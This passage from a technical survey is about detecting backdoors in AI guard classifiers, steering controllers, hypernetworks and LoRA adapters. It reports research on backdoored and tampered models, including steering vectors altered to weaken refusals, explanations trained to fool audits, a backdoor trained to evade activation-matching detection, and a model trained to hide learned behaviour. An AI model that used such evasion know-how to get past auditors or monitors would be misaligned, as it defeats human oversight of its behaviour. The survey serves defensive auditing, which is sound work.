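A gradient-based search starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly changes it, using gradients to estimate which changes will make the unwanted behavior more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried three such methods, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches found other strings that produced the behavior. Many such strings exist even for models without a backdoor, and nothing in the search favors the planted one.

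The gradients may also give little guidance toward a trigger, because a string that is almost right may have no effect. Token look-up doesn't need them, since it tries each candidate and measures the result. But the comparison was uneven, because the look-up already had the trigger in its list, while the gradient methods had to construct it.

Token look-up fails when almost any string changes the verdict. On one Qwen3-4B classifier, 97% of the random candidates changed the verdict, so the trigger's first place in the ranking meant nothing. On a classifier built from OLMo-3-7B, the trigger ranked only 23rd. An auditor can still conclude that a guard is unfit for use if adding a random word makes it call harmful prompts safe, whether or not anyone planted a trigger in it.

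Hughes and colleagues also propose a filter that separates planted triggers from other effective strings. It requires the weights θ. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly the model's activations on input x point in a direction associated with a behavior such as refusal. The filter uses the mixed second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

and its largest singular value, σ₁, which measures how strongly a small change in the input can alter the weights' influence on the behavior. For each candidate c, the auditor calculates

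ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

Planted triggers tended to bypass the normal refusal mechanism, which lowered σ₁. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most false positives and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Elsewhere the paper gives the cutoff as 0.70, so an auditor should calibrate it on models known to be clean or poisoned before relying on it. For a guard, B would also need a direction that represents "unsafe".

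When a backdoor is tied to a concept, a list of test phrases may lead an auditor to the right subject even if it lacks the exact trigger. One of the models had learned its trigger from phrases for Joe Biden, but phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, with success rates of up to 97%.

### Checking the guard's stated reason

An auditor without the weights can use another clue if the guard explains its verdicts. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026), the classifier returns a label and a one-sentence summary of its reason. A backdoor that changes only the label often leaves the model with a reason that has little to do with the input. The score, Groundedness Drift, measures this:

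D(x) = 1 − max( G_words, G_clause )

G_words is the share of the reason's content words that also appear in the input. G_clause is the highest similarity between the reason and any clause of the input, with rarer words counting for more. If four of the five content words in a reason come from the customer's message, D is at most 0.2. If none do and no clause is similar to the reason, D is 1.

To set the thresholds, the auditor runs the classifier on 256 clean examples and groups them by the label it gives. Each label's threshold is the value of D that only 5% of its group exceeds. A person reviews any new verdict whose D is above the threshold for its label. With two equally common labels, each threshold is a rough estimate because it depends on only about six extreme examples.

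Liu and Zou planted four kinds of backdoor in two language models with 7 billion parameters, for five tasks. Without the audit, at least 98.7% of triggered inputs received the attacker's label. The table gives the share that still did so and also passed the audit, with the range across the four kinds:

| Task | Qwen2.5: attacks that passed | Qwen2.5: clean inputs flagged | Mistral: attacks that passed | Mistral: clean inputs flagged |
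|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (movie reviews) | 0–0.7% | 2.2–2.5% | 0–0.4% | 2.2–3.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (movie reviews) | 0–0.6% | 1.8% | 0% | 1.7–3.2% |
| TREC (types of question) | 0% | 0–0.2% | 0% | 0–0.2% |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 1.3–1.9% | 3.3–3.7% | 1.3–1.4% | 2.5–3.3% |
| AG News (news topics) | 1.2–50.3% | 2.2–3.3% | 1.0% | 3.0–3.7% |

On the toxic comments, 68% to 98% of attacks on the Qwen model got past ONION, an older detector that looks for words that don't fit their context. Groundedness Drift did badly against only one kind of backdoor, on AG News, where it missed half the attacks on the Qwen model. It missed only 1% of the same attacks on Mistral, so the method depends on the explanations a particular model generates.

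Jigsaw is the task most like a guard's, but its backdoor made the classifier call comments toxic, whereas an attacker would usually want a guard to call harmful messages safe. The reason given for a "safe" verdict may be vague even when no backdoor caused the verdict, because a harmless message has no offending words to cite. The audit's threshold for "safe" verdicts would then be higher and the audit less sensitive, so an auditor should separately test backdoors that produce "safe" verdicts.

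The larger weakness is that an attacker can train the explanations too. When Liu and Zou did this on AG News, 69% to 92% of attacks passed even with a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean inputs. They then added a second stage, which prompts the classifier to quote its evidence. It then classifies the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and separate parts of the text. This lowered the share that passed to 46% to 63% but required up to 12 queries per input. Even when they allowed 20% false positives, 43% to 51% still passed. Quotes can mislead even when they come from the input, and the second stage relies on the compromised model to check itself.

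### Comparing a suspect model with a public one

An auditor who has the weights and a clean public model can look for unusual behavior without guessing what it is. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train the public model to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training loss adds up the differences over the layers l:

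L = average over prompts of Σ_l ‖ h_l^public(x) − h_l^suspect(x) ‖²

Like the substitutes in Christiano and colleagues' defense, the public model probably never sees the trigger and so learns only the suspect's normal behavior. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and scores each one by how far their activations still differ in direction:

s(x) = Σ_l ( 1 − cos( h_l^public(x), h_l^suspect(x) ) )

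Haselhorst and colleagues took a model that quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter and tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts. A group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and one about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.7 above. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they would point an auditor toward it.

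The researchers tried the method on 12 models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had backdoors or other hidden behavior. It ranked relevant groups above chance in all of them, though only slightly for one model suspected of political censorship, where no relevant group reached the top ten. The researchers had included a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any broad collection to cover those subjects. The method is weak on meaningless triggers, such as a random string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles them.

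Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to evade this test. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st, and the backdoor worked 48% of the time instead of always. They conclude that hiding the signal damages the backdoor. That is encouraging, but an attacker who can try again could still use a trigger that works about half the time.

None of the 12 models was a guard. For a guard fine-tuned from a public model, the obvious comparison is with that public model, but the guard's training should make it process harmful prompts differently. If the ordinary prompts in the matching data include nothing harmful, every harmful subject might look suspicious. The auditor should therefore add common harmful requests, so that the public model learns the guard's normal response to them.

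### Which access each method needs

Given the theoretical limits on testing, none of these methods can rule out every backdoor, and an auditor's choice will depend mostly on access.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by language and subject | Queries and correctly labeled cases | Unplanted errors | Subjects outside the test |
| Deleting or shuffling rules | Queries to a guard that reads a policy | Verdicts that don't depend on the policy | Errors in guards with fixed rules |
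| Token look-up | Millions of queries and a known behavior to test for | Short triggers | Long phrases, topics and styles |
| Groundedness Drift | Queries, stated reasons and 256 clean examples | Triggered inputs as they arrive | Backdoors that also manipulate the reason |
| Activation matching | Weights of the suspect and of a clean public model | Subjects close to the trigger | Triggers without a meaning |

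ToxScreen's auditor has the guard's weights, but token look-up uses only the guard's verdicts. A vendor that refuses to share the weights could still make token look-up possible by allowing enough queries.

### Testing a guard that switches steering on or off

An auditor can run most of the same tests on a guard that controls steering, recording whether it turns steering on instead of recording a verdict. In Weighted Activation Steering, the auditor records the steering strength, which should be high only for harmful prompts. This doesn't require generating an answer, so large tests take much less compute. The two error rates, measured for each language and subject, are the share of harmless prompts that turn steering on and the share of harmful prompts that leave it off.

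The auditor should run token look-up in both directions, ranking candidates by how much they lower the strength on harmful prompts and by how much they raise it on harmless ones. The second ranking matters because a trigger that turns refusal on could block customers' harmless requests. Groundedness Drift can't be used because the switch doesn't output a reason. Instead of activation matching, the auditor could train a substitute for the controller on ordinary prompts and look for subjects on which their outputs differ. These methods test only the switch, and finding a backdoor in the vector or adapter that it turns on requires others.

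A guard that reads activations also needs retesting whenever the target model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained simple guards on models' activations and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced each model with an updated version without changing the guards. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

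The guards' AUC moved by at most 0.0058 in any of these cases, so a test of how well they ranked prompts would have missed the problem. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations would push about 15% of harmless prompts over that threshold, but AUC would stay the same because the order of the prompts is unchanged.

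Shire and Kim address this by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the threshold and running them again after each update. The average and spread of the new scores give an estimate of the new false-positive rate without new labels. In their first set of updates, across all the layers they tested, this check flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and passed 89.8% of the others. Setting a new threshold on the same prompts brought the rate back to about 1%. The stored prompts need protection, because when an attacker had replaced 1% of them with harmful ones, the guard with the new threshold flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

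Harmless prompts can't show whether the guard still catches harmful ones. Shire and Kim also simulated an attacker who controlled the update and wanted the guard to miss one category of harm. For one of the three categories they tried, the attack succeeded in three of five runs without being detected by the AUC test or the check on harmless prompts. Labeled harmful prompts from all three categories revealed it each time, so the auditor should keep some for every kind of harm the guard is supposed to catch.

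## How is a backdoor found when the controller's output is a vector or a set of weights?

When a controller outputs a vector or an adapter, an auditor can examine that one edit or the controller that produced it. Examining a single edit takes less work, but finding one adapter clean is little evidence that the next one from the same hypernetwork will be.

### One edit or the whole generator

Suppose the pharmacy uses a hypernetwork like Doc-to-LoRA to turn each product manual into an adapter. A tampered hypernetwork might write the same backdoor into every adapter, so each one misbehaves when a customer names a certain brand. Or it might write normal adapters for almost all manuals and a harmful one for any manual that contains a trigger phrase.

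If every adapter carries the backdoor, scanning any one of them could reveal it, though the auditor would have no clean adapter from that hypernetwork for comparison. If the hypernetwork produces a backdoored adapter only when the manual contains the trigger, the auditor could scan thousands of adapters without finding one. By the 3/n rule, if 300 adapters from ordinary manuals are all clean and the scanner misses no backdoors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the hypernetwork produces backdoored adapters for fewer than 1% of such manuals.

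The pharmacy can avoid this problem by scanning every adapter before using it, which is practical when there is one adapter per manual. But HyperSteer generates a new vector for every question, so any check on its vectors has to be automatic and very fast.

*How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?* (Lai, Phan and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few dishonest participants in a joint training project could make the shared hypernetwork write a backdoor into the honest participants' models. The hypernetwork wrote small image classifiers for 100 participants, who sent it updates without sharing their data.

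Lai and colleagues tested two defenses. In the first, the server trimmed the most extreme updates. With 1 to 10 dishonest participants, trimming cut the backdoor's success rate by about 40% on average, but with 15 to 20, the backdoor still worked 52% to 71% of the time. Heavier trimming lowered accuracy on ordinary images from about 80% to between 62% and 68%.

The second defense, differential privacy, limits how much any one participant can influence the hypernetwork. Even with this defense and only one dishonest participant, the backdoor worked more than 40% of the time in the models of 10 honest participants. On a simpler set of images, it worked that often in the models of 22. An average over all 100 models would have understated the danger to those participants.

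The backdoored hypernetwork's classifiers were about 6 points less accurate than clean ones, but the server had no clean version to compare them with. An auditor who receives a finished hypernetwork also lacks a clean version, and can't use either defense because both work only during training. The percentages come from small image classifiers, so they are little evidence about language-model adapters. But a hypernetwork that generates adapters also produces all its outputs from the same weights, so one act of tampering can reach every user.

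### Vectors: protecting a known direction

People who build steering vectors often share them along with the texts used to compute them. They usually compute a vector by averaging the target model's activations on texts with some property, such as a request to answer in Spanish, and subtracting its average activations on the same texts without that property. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi et al., 2026) studied what a user can detect after someone tampers with such a package. A tampered vector passed a reproducibility check, a reading of its source texts and a test of its advertised effect.

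The reproducibility check proves only that the vector came from those texts. Reading them didn't help much either: when a language model screened the tampered texts, it flagged 1.8% of them. Yet with the tampered vectors in place, the targets complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests. With clean vectors, the figure was below 11% in seven of the eight combinations of model and effect. (In the eighth, even the clean vector rarely produced its advertised effect, which would have made a careful user suspicious.)

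All three checks used harmless material, and the fault appeared only on harmful requests. There was no trigger phrase to guess, so an auditor could have found the problem by running any standard set of harmful requests with and without the vector.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tested a repair that works whether or not anyone has tampered with the vector. It needs a direction r along which the target's refusals weaken. To estimate r, they averaged the target's activations on 128 harmless prompts, subtracted the average on 128 harmful ones, and scaled the result to length 1. The repair then removes whatever part of the steering vector v lies along r, just as Fein and colleagues removed bias directions from a reward model's activations:

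v′ = v − (v · r) r

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let v = (4, 1, 3) and r = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

v · r = 4 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3

v′ = (4, 1, 3) − 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (4, −0.8, 0.6)

The repaired vector no longer has a component along r, since −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. If the first number makes the target answer in Spanish, that effect is unchanged.

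On average, the repair recovered 82% of the gap between tampered and clean vectors. For example, if a target complied with 5% of harmful requests under a clean vector and 55% under a tampered one, recovering 82% of the gap would lower the rate from 55% to 14%. The repair mostly preserved the advertised effect, whose success rate on harmless prompts changed by at most 9 points. It had almost no effect on clean vectors, so a user could apply it routinely.

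The same direction can also help detect tampering. The cosine similarity between v and r is about 0.59 in the example above. In the experiments, it was between −0.10 and 0.10 for clean vectors and averaged 0.22 to 0.59 for tampered ones. An attacker who knew about the check might try to keep the similarity below the limit. In a simulation of this with a limit of 0.10, which covered only one combination of model and effect, the attacker regained only 3% of the gap.

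The repair works only if the auditor knows which direction to protect. It would not have protected the pharmacy from a vector that deletes safety warnings, because a target can drop its warnings without refusing less often. The auditor would have to estimate a separate direction from answers with and without warnings, and would do so only if they had already thought of that danger.

Refusal involves more than one direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors nobody had tampered with also changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, and that the effect was greater in larger models. Removing the refusal component helped but didn't fully restore safety. An auditor who finds that a vector weakens refusals has therefore found a fault, but hasn't shown that anyone planted it.

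*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) gives a likely reason. Several independent directions contribute to refusal, and a given vector doesn't always weaken refusal through the standard one. The paper's alternative, CAST, searches each vector for a component whose removal restores refusals of harmful requests while preserving the vector's intended effect and limiting refusals of harmless requests.

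For a controller that writes vectors, software can project a refusal direction out of every vector before it reaches the target. This covers instructions the auditor never tested, which a sample of clean vectors cannot do. But the projection also removes changes the operator wants. Weighted Activation Steering, for example, intervenes entirely along a refusal direction, so the projection would cancel most of the intervention. In that case, the software should remove the component only when it points toward weaker refusals.

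### Scanning adapters

Unlike a fixed vector, an adapter can contain its own trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that turn a small Qwen model into a guard against prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions. Some of the adapters had a backdoor that made the guard let malicious prompts through. On ordinary test prompts, the backdoored adapters were about 95% accurate, much like the clean ones.

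Lelle's behavioral probing runs the adapter on a short list of phrases:

1. Put each of 21 phrases in front of known malicious prompts.
2. For each phrase, record the share of those prompts that the guard calls harmless.
3. Calculate the average share over all the phrases.
4. Calculate the gap between the highest share and that average.

In a clean adapter, the highest share was 2% and the average was near zero. In an adapter with a weak backdoor, the highest was 28% and the average was 7%. In one with a strong backdoor, the highest was 100% and the average was 30%, because several phrases triggered the backdoor.

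Token look-up tries thousands of strings, but this list could be short because the backdoor also responded to phrases that shared a distinctive word with the trigger. The method caught all 30 backdoored adapters when the list contained such related phrases, even if the trigger itself was missing. With no related phrases, it caught 25 or 26, depending on which of the two numbers Lelle used, and the ones it missed had weak backdoors. When a different trigger made of common words was used, the backdoor did not respond to the other phrases on the list, and the gap was useless for detecting it.

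None of these tests flagged a clean adapter, but Lelle had only four clean adapters and set the thresholds just high enough to pass them. A fifth clean adapter would be as likely as any of the other four to score highest, so it would have about a 1 in 5 chance of exceeding the threshold. A company that screened 1,000 clean adapters this way might wrongly reject 200.

The second method, weight scanning, never runs the model. For each weight matrix that the adapter changes, the scanner measures the typical size of an entry in the change:

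s = ‖BA‖_F / √(d_in · d_out)

Here ‖BA‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in BA, and d_in and d_out are the matrix's dimensions. The statistic is the standard deviation of s across the 196 matrices that the adapters changed. It was higher in all 30 backdoored adapters than in any of the four clean ones, but the lowest backdoored value was only 1% above the highest clean one.

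That margin did not hold on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 because the random starting values of training affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. The threshold also failed when the adapter's rank, the smaller dimension of B and A, changed. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

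On a small Llama model, the original statistic failed, but four others separated the two groups perfectly. This is weak evidence because the test used only six adapters. With so few, even a meaningless statistic has at least a 10% chance of separating the groups perfectly in one direction or the other, so some of the 19 statistics in Lelle's set could do so by chance. Behavioral probing did better, since its original thresholds worked on both of the other models.

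Lelle also looked for the part of the adapter that produced the backdoor by replacing the outputs of selected matrices with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of one type of matrix in four middle-to-late layers cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%. The matrices that had grown most did not have the greatest effect, so the largest change in a weight scan may not be the harmful one.

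Another scanner got even better results. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarized each adapter by 20 numbers describing how it changes the attention matrices, which move information between tokens. They trained a simple classifier on these summaries, using adapters known to be clean or poisoned. It correctly classified every unseen adapter for three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

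The two scanners examine different parts of an adapter. In Lelle's adapters, poisoning had changed the attention matrices least, and several statistics of the kind that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used did little better than chance. Each scanner may have learned the traces that one backdoor method leaves, as one would expect from Pichler and colleagues' theorem.

A hypernetwork can partly make up for the shortage of clean adapters. The auditor can use it to generate thousands of adapters from ordinary instructions, measure how much the statistic varies among them, and set the threshold from that variation. The threshold then accounts for the model, the rank and the patterns typical of the hypernetwork's output. This helps only when harmful adapters are rare, because a backdoor that the hypernetwork puts into every adapter would also be in the reference set.

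Adapters that look harmless alone must also be tested together. In *LoRango* (2026), pairs of image-model adapters designed for the attack produced the attacker's result in about 98% of images when combined, but in only 2.8% to 4.6% when loaded alone. The paper also cites similar work in which combined adapters suppressed a language model's refusals. A library of 20 adapters has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 triples, so auditors should start with the combinations that operators use. For Doc-to-LoRA, that means testing the stacked adapter for a whole manual as well as the adapter for each chunk.

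### Watching the directions that an adapter changed

A scan gives a single result for an adapter. WeightWatch, the method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), instead uses the change in weights to decide what to monitor while the model runs. It needs the weights from before and after the edit, but no training data or examples of the trigger.

It starts by splitting the change to a weight matrix, ΔW, into separate directions:

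ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

This is the singular value decomposition. Each u_i is a direction in the layer's output, and σ_i is the strength of the change along it. WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest directions for each of two matrices per layer. It then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any later input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range.

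Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests:

| Models | Triggered answers flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four with LoRA adapters | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| A fifth with a LoRA adapter | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| 45 with all weights fine-tuned (averages for three types of trigger) | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Five with poisoned reinforcement learning (average) | 99.8% | 0.70% |

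The result in the second row is probably weak because the trigger words also occurred in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges, so the method had learned to treat them as normal. The method did much better with different trigger words.

Hidden behavior tied to a subject was sometimes harder to catch. Zhong and Raghunathan also used WeightWatch to look for questions about the forgotten topic in three models that other researchers had trained to forget one. It flagged 91% and 95% of answers in two of the models but only 36% in the third.

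The false-positive rate follows the same logic as the fifth clean adapter. After n − 1 conversations, the next one has at most a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the rate is therefore at most about

2t / n

A 32-layer model has 40 × 32 = 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 conversations. The real rate can be much lower, because one unusual conversation often breaks several records at once.

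An adapter of rank 16 changes each matrix along at most 16 directions, so an auditor could watch all of them and miss no part of the change to those matrices. The difficulty for hypernetworks is that each adapter must be used in enough conversations to set the ranges for its directions. A permanent adapter for a product manual might be used enough, but if an agent gets a new adapter after every failed attempt, none of its adapters ever will be.

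An auditor can also use the method before deployment, by reading the conversations that produced the highest and lowest values. Using a million conversations, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions in public models linked to mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A follow-up test confirmed that the Qwen model used emoji in 50% of suitable answers, against 26% and 6% for the other two models. However, they point out that this audit can't reveal a backdoor unless the trigger happens to be in one of the conversations.

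### Putting an edit into words

The methods so far tell an auditor that something is odd, or when. Two others try to say what an edit does.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a model's predictions before and after fine-tuning. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. For token v after text x, the change is

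Δ^v(x) = logit_after − logit_before

The auditor runs both versions on about 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first 30 positions in each text, software lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, which gives 30,000 lists. It then ranks the tokens by how many lists they appear in. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a token chosen at random would appear in about 23 lists, so one that appears in thousands deserves attention. Grouping tokens that rise in the same contexts can separate two subjects the model learned together.

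The hardest test used a model that other researchers had trained to treat 52 false claims about what reward models score highly as true, to act on them and to hide that it did so. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the claims. For example, "chocolate" ranked high, and one claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The words it found also depended on the kind of text used. Spanish texts brought up color words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

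Kocher and colleagues knew the 52 claims when they matched words to them, but a real auditor would not. Names of chemical elements also ranked high, and few people would guess from "aluminum" and "sodium" that the model had learned to add atomic numbers. An auditor can use the list to choose which subjects to ask about, but still has to find the behavior.

Diff Mining needs only the logits, so it should work on steering vectors and adapters as well as fine-tuned models. The pharmacy's auditor could run the assistant on general web text with and without the vector for "be cautious", then rank the tokens by how much more likely the vector made them. A high rank for "doctor" would point to the parcel error, and high ranks for "may" and "possibly" would point to the hedging. This test could easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the web text would never activate it.

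Natural Language Autoencoders describe a model's activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the target at Anthropic. The verbalizer takes an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can do this well, by reducing

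‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name HyperSteer as the reconstructor's closest precedent, and they also used the reconstructor to steer the target model. When the target was about to finish a rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, used the reconstructor to convert both versions to activations, and added the difference to the target's activations. This worked about half the time, which is some evidence that the descriptions reflect what the target is doing.

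A different experiment is more useful for auditing a vector. The researchers steered Claude Opus 4.6 toward or away from the belief that it was being tested. On all six benchmarks they tried, the verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned testing more often when the model was steered toward that belief and less often when it was steered away. An auditor could likewise compare descriptions of the target's activations with and without an unknown vector applied. Having the verbalizer describe the vector alone would be riskier, because it was trained on whole activations.

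Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the method to an AI agent that was auditing a Claude model with the same 52 false beliefs. The agent could discover that the model's odd habits came from beliefs about reward models, even without the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help it do this. But the method's descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found, and descriptions from a later layer never mentioned reward models.

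The descriptions can also be false. One description, generated from a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring tokens. An auditor should therefore look for repetition and confirm anything important by another method. The compute required is another obstacle. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, and training the pair for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

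Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a backdoored model may be unable to describe its own trigger. A verbalizer made from a copy of that model could then miss the trigger even if it described everything else.

### When the trigger is the missing piece

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried in 2025 to recover triggers directly. They assumed that the auditor knows the bad behavior and that the trigger is an idea, such as fruit, rather than a meaningless string. Their best method combines labeled sparse autoencoder features into a steering vector, which it trains to produce the behavior on ordinary prompts. The labels of the features in that vector should then indicate the trigger.

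The method worked on simple backdoors. One model gave a fixed refusal whenever a prompt involved fruit, and the method found features for berries and nuts. In a blind test, one researcher built a backdoored model and a second researcher worked out that its trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

The method failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the banana warning, the method found vectors that produced the warning but had no visible connection to peanuts. In an ordinary Llama model, it also failed to get from "Phobos and Deimos" back to Mars, the planet they orbit. The gradient searches that Hughes and colleagues ran on backdoored models failed in a similar way.

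The simple backdoors may have been easy to find because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in a model's activations, a problem that affects much of the evidence in this field. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 test models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject. The researchers averaged the change that fine-tuning caused in activations over the first five tokens of random web text. Adding this average to the model as a steering vector made it write text like its fine-tuning data, even when the prompt was about something else. An AI agent with this information identified the broad subject more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

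Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Developers normally train on mixed data, so a detector that succeeds on narrow test models may do much worse on real ones. Diff Mining was less affected than the averaging method by mixtures of up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. Lelle's adapters learned a single task from about 570 examples, and a backdoor may be harder to detect in an adapter with broader training.

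The warning probably applies more strongly to a generator than to the edits it produces. An adapter for one manual is a narrow change, so it may well leave a readable trace. HyperSteer's training data was far broader, and the examples that plant a backdoor in the controller might make up only a tiny fraction of it.

To measure how often a detection method misses backdoors, the developer can retrain copies of the controller on its normal data, adding a harmless test backdoor to each. The auditor then looks for the backdoors without knowing their triggers. If the method finds the backdoor in each of 20 copies, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of backdoors of that kind. The auditor should also test more than four clean copies to measure the false alarm rate.

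## What can catch a faulty controller while it is running?

An audit before deployment can miss a fault, so operators also need safeguards while the controller is running. Software can replace a bad intervention with a safer one, limit how far any intervention goes, or flag suspicious ones for people to check.

### A guard for learned optimizers

Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, run a standard optimizer beside the learned one and keep whichever result is better. In their experiments, each round has four steps:

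1. Copy the target's current weights, so that both optimizers start from the same place.
2. Let the learned optimizer take 10 steps on one copy and plain gradient descent take 10 steps on the other, using the same 10 batches of training data.
3. Calculate each copy's average loss on 10 new batches.
4. Keep the copy with the lower loss and start the next round from it.

The comparison comes after 10 steps because the learned optimizer often raised the loss before lowering it. The learned optimizer is compared again in every round, even if it did worse in an earlier one.

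Vítků and colleagues had meta-trained this optimizer on 100-step runs with a small network that classified handwritten digits. On that task it beat gradient descent for about 1,000 steps, then began to diverge. The guarded version kept the fast start and then relied on gradient descent. On a different type of network, the learned optimizer diverged quickly, and the guarded run did about as well as gradient descent alone. The guard requires computing both the learned optimizer's updates and gradient descent's, plus the losses to compare them.

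The guard also comes with a proof. Write f for the loss, w for the target's weights and λ for the step size of gradient descent. If the guard compares exact losses after every step, then

f(w_next) ≤ f(w − λ∇f(w)) ≤ f(w) − λ(1 − λL/2) · ‖∇f(w)‖²

The first inequality is the guard's own rule. The second is a standard result for gradient descent, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. If λ is below 2/L, every step lowers the loss by at least a known amount, however bad the learned optimizer's proposals are. If the loss is also strongly convex (it has at least a minimum amount of curvature everywhere), the weights converge to the values that minimize it. With random batches, the proof also needs unbiased gradients of limited variance and a step size that shrinks over time.

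Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the guarded run can at best approach a local minimum, as gradient descent does. The guard estimates the loss from only ten batches. Late in some runs, the two copies' losses differed by less than the noise in that estimate, so the guard often kept the wrong copy and training became unstable. Comparing them on thousands of batches fixed this. The fallback must also be stable. When Vítků and colleagues set too large a step size for gradient descent, the guarded run diverged as soon as it switched to gradient descent.

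In *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods*, Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki (2026) keep the classical method and use learned models only to supply single numbers, mainly when that method stalls or has to restart. The software rejects a number if the situation is unlike the model's training records, and it ensures that every step leads downhill and isn't too long. On 480 test problems, this approach made all six classical methods more robust but slower.

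A loss guard can catch only faults that raise the loss. Suppose a tampered optimizer trains the pharmacy's model to drop safety warnings whenever a question names a particular brand. If the training data contains no such question, the backdoor doesn't change the loss, so the guard accepts it. If the tampered optimizer also lowers the loss faster than gradient descent, the guard would rarely intervene.

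### An equivalent for steering

If a steering controller is faulty, software can fall back on the unsteered target model. It could generate a steered and an unsteered answer and let a judge pick the better one. But this is best-of-2 selection, so a judge that overrates words like "may" and "possibly" would keep the hedging answers. A simple automatic check, such as whether an answer still contains a required warning, would be more reliable.

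Another option is to decide whether to steer before doing so. The gate in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compares each prompt's activations with those of a reference set. It weakens steering as prompts become less typical and switches it off for a prompt less typical than any in the set. If the pharmacy's reference prompts all concerned medicines, such a gate might switch off steering for the question about a late parcel, and the customer would get an unsteered answer. The gate would probably miss a trigger word in an otherwise normal question about painkillers.

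Gates can also reduce side effects. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), researchers steered three models toward admitting that they didn't know an answer. With a gate, abstention rose by 29, 25 and 17 percentage points on questions the models were unsure of and would have got wrong. Steering every question, with the same level of side effects elsewhere, raised it by 25, 12 and 15 points.

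### Limiting how far an edit can go

Activation capping limits how far the target's activations can move in one chosen direction. With v for the direction (a vector of length 1), h for the activations and τ for the limit,

h′ = h − max(0, v·h − τ) v

A cap placed after the controller's edit limits v·h, the total component of the activation h along the unit vector v, whatever caused it. If v·h is 5 and the limit is 2, the software subtracts 3v, and if v·h is below 2, it changes nothing. The projection defense instead removes a direction from the steering vector.

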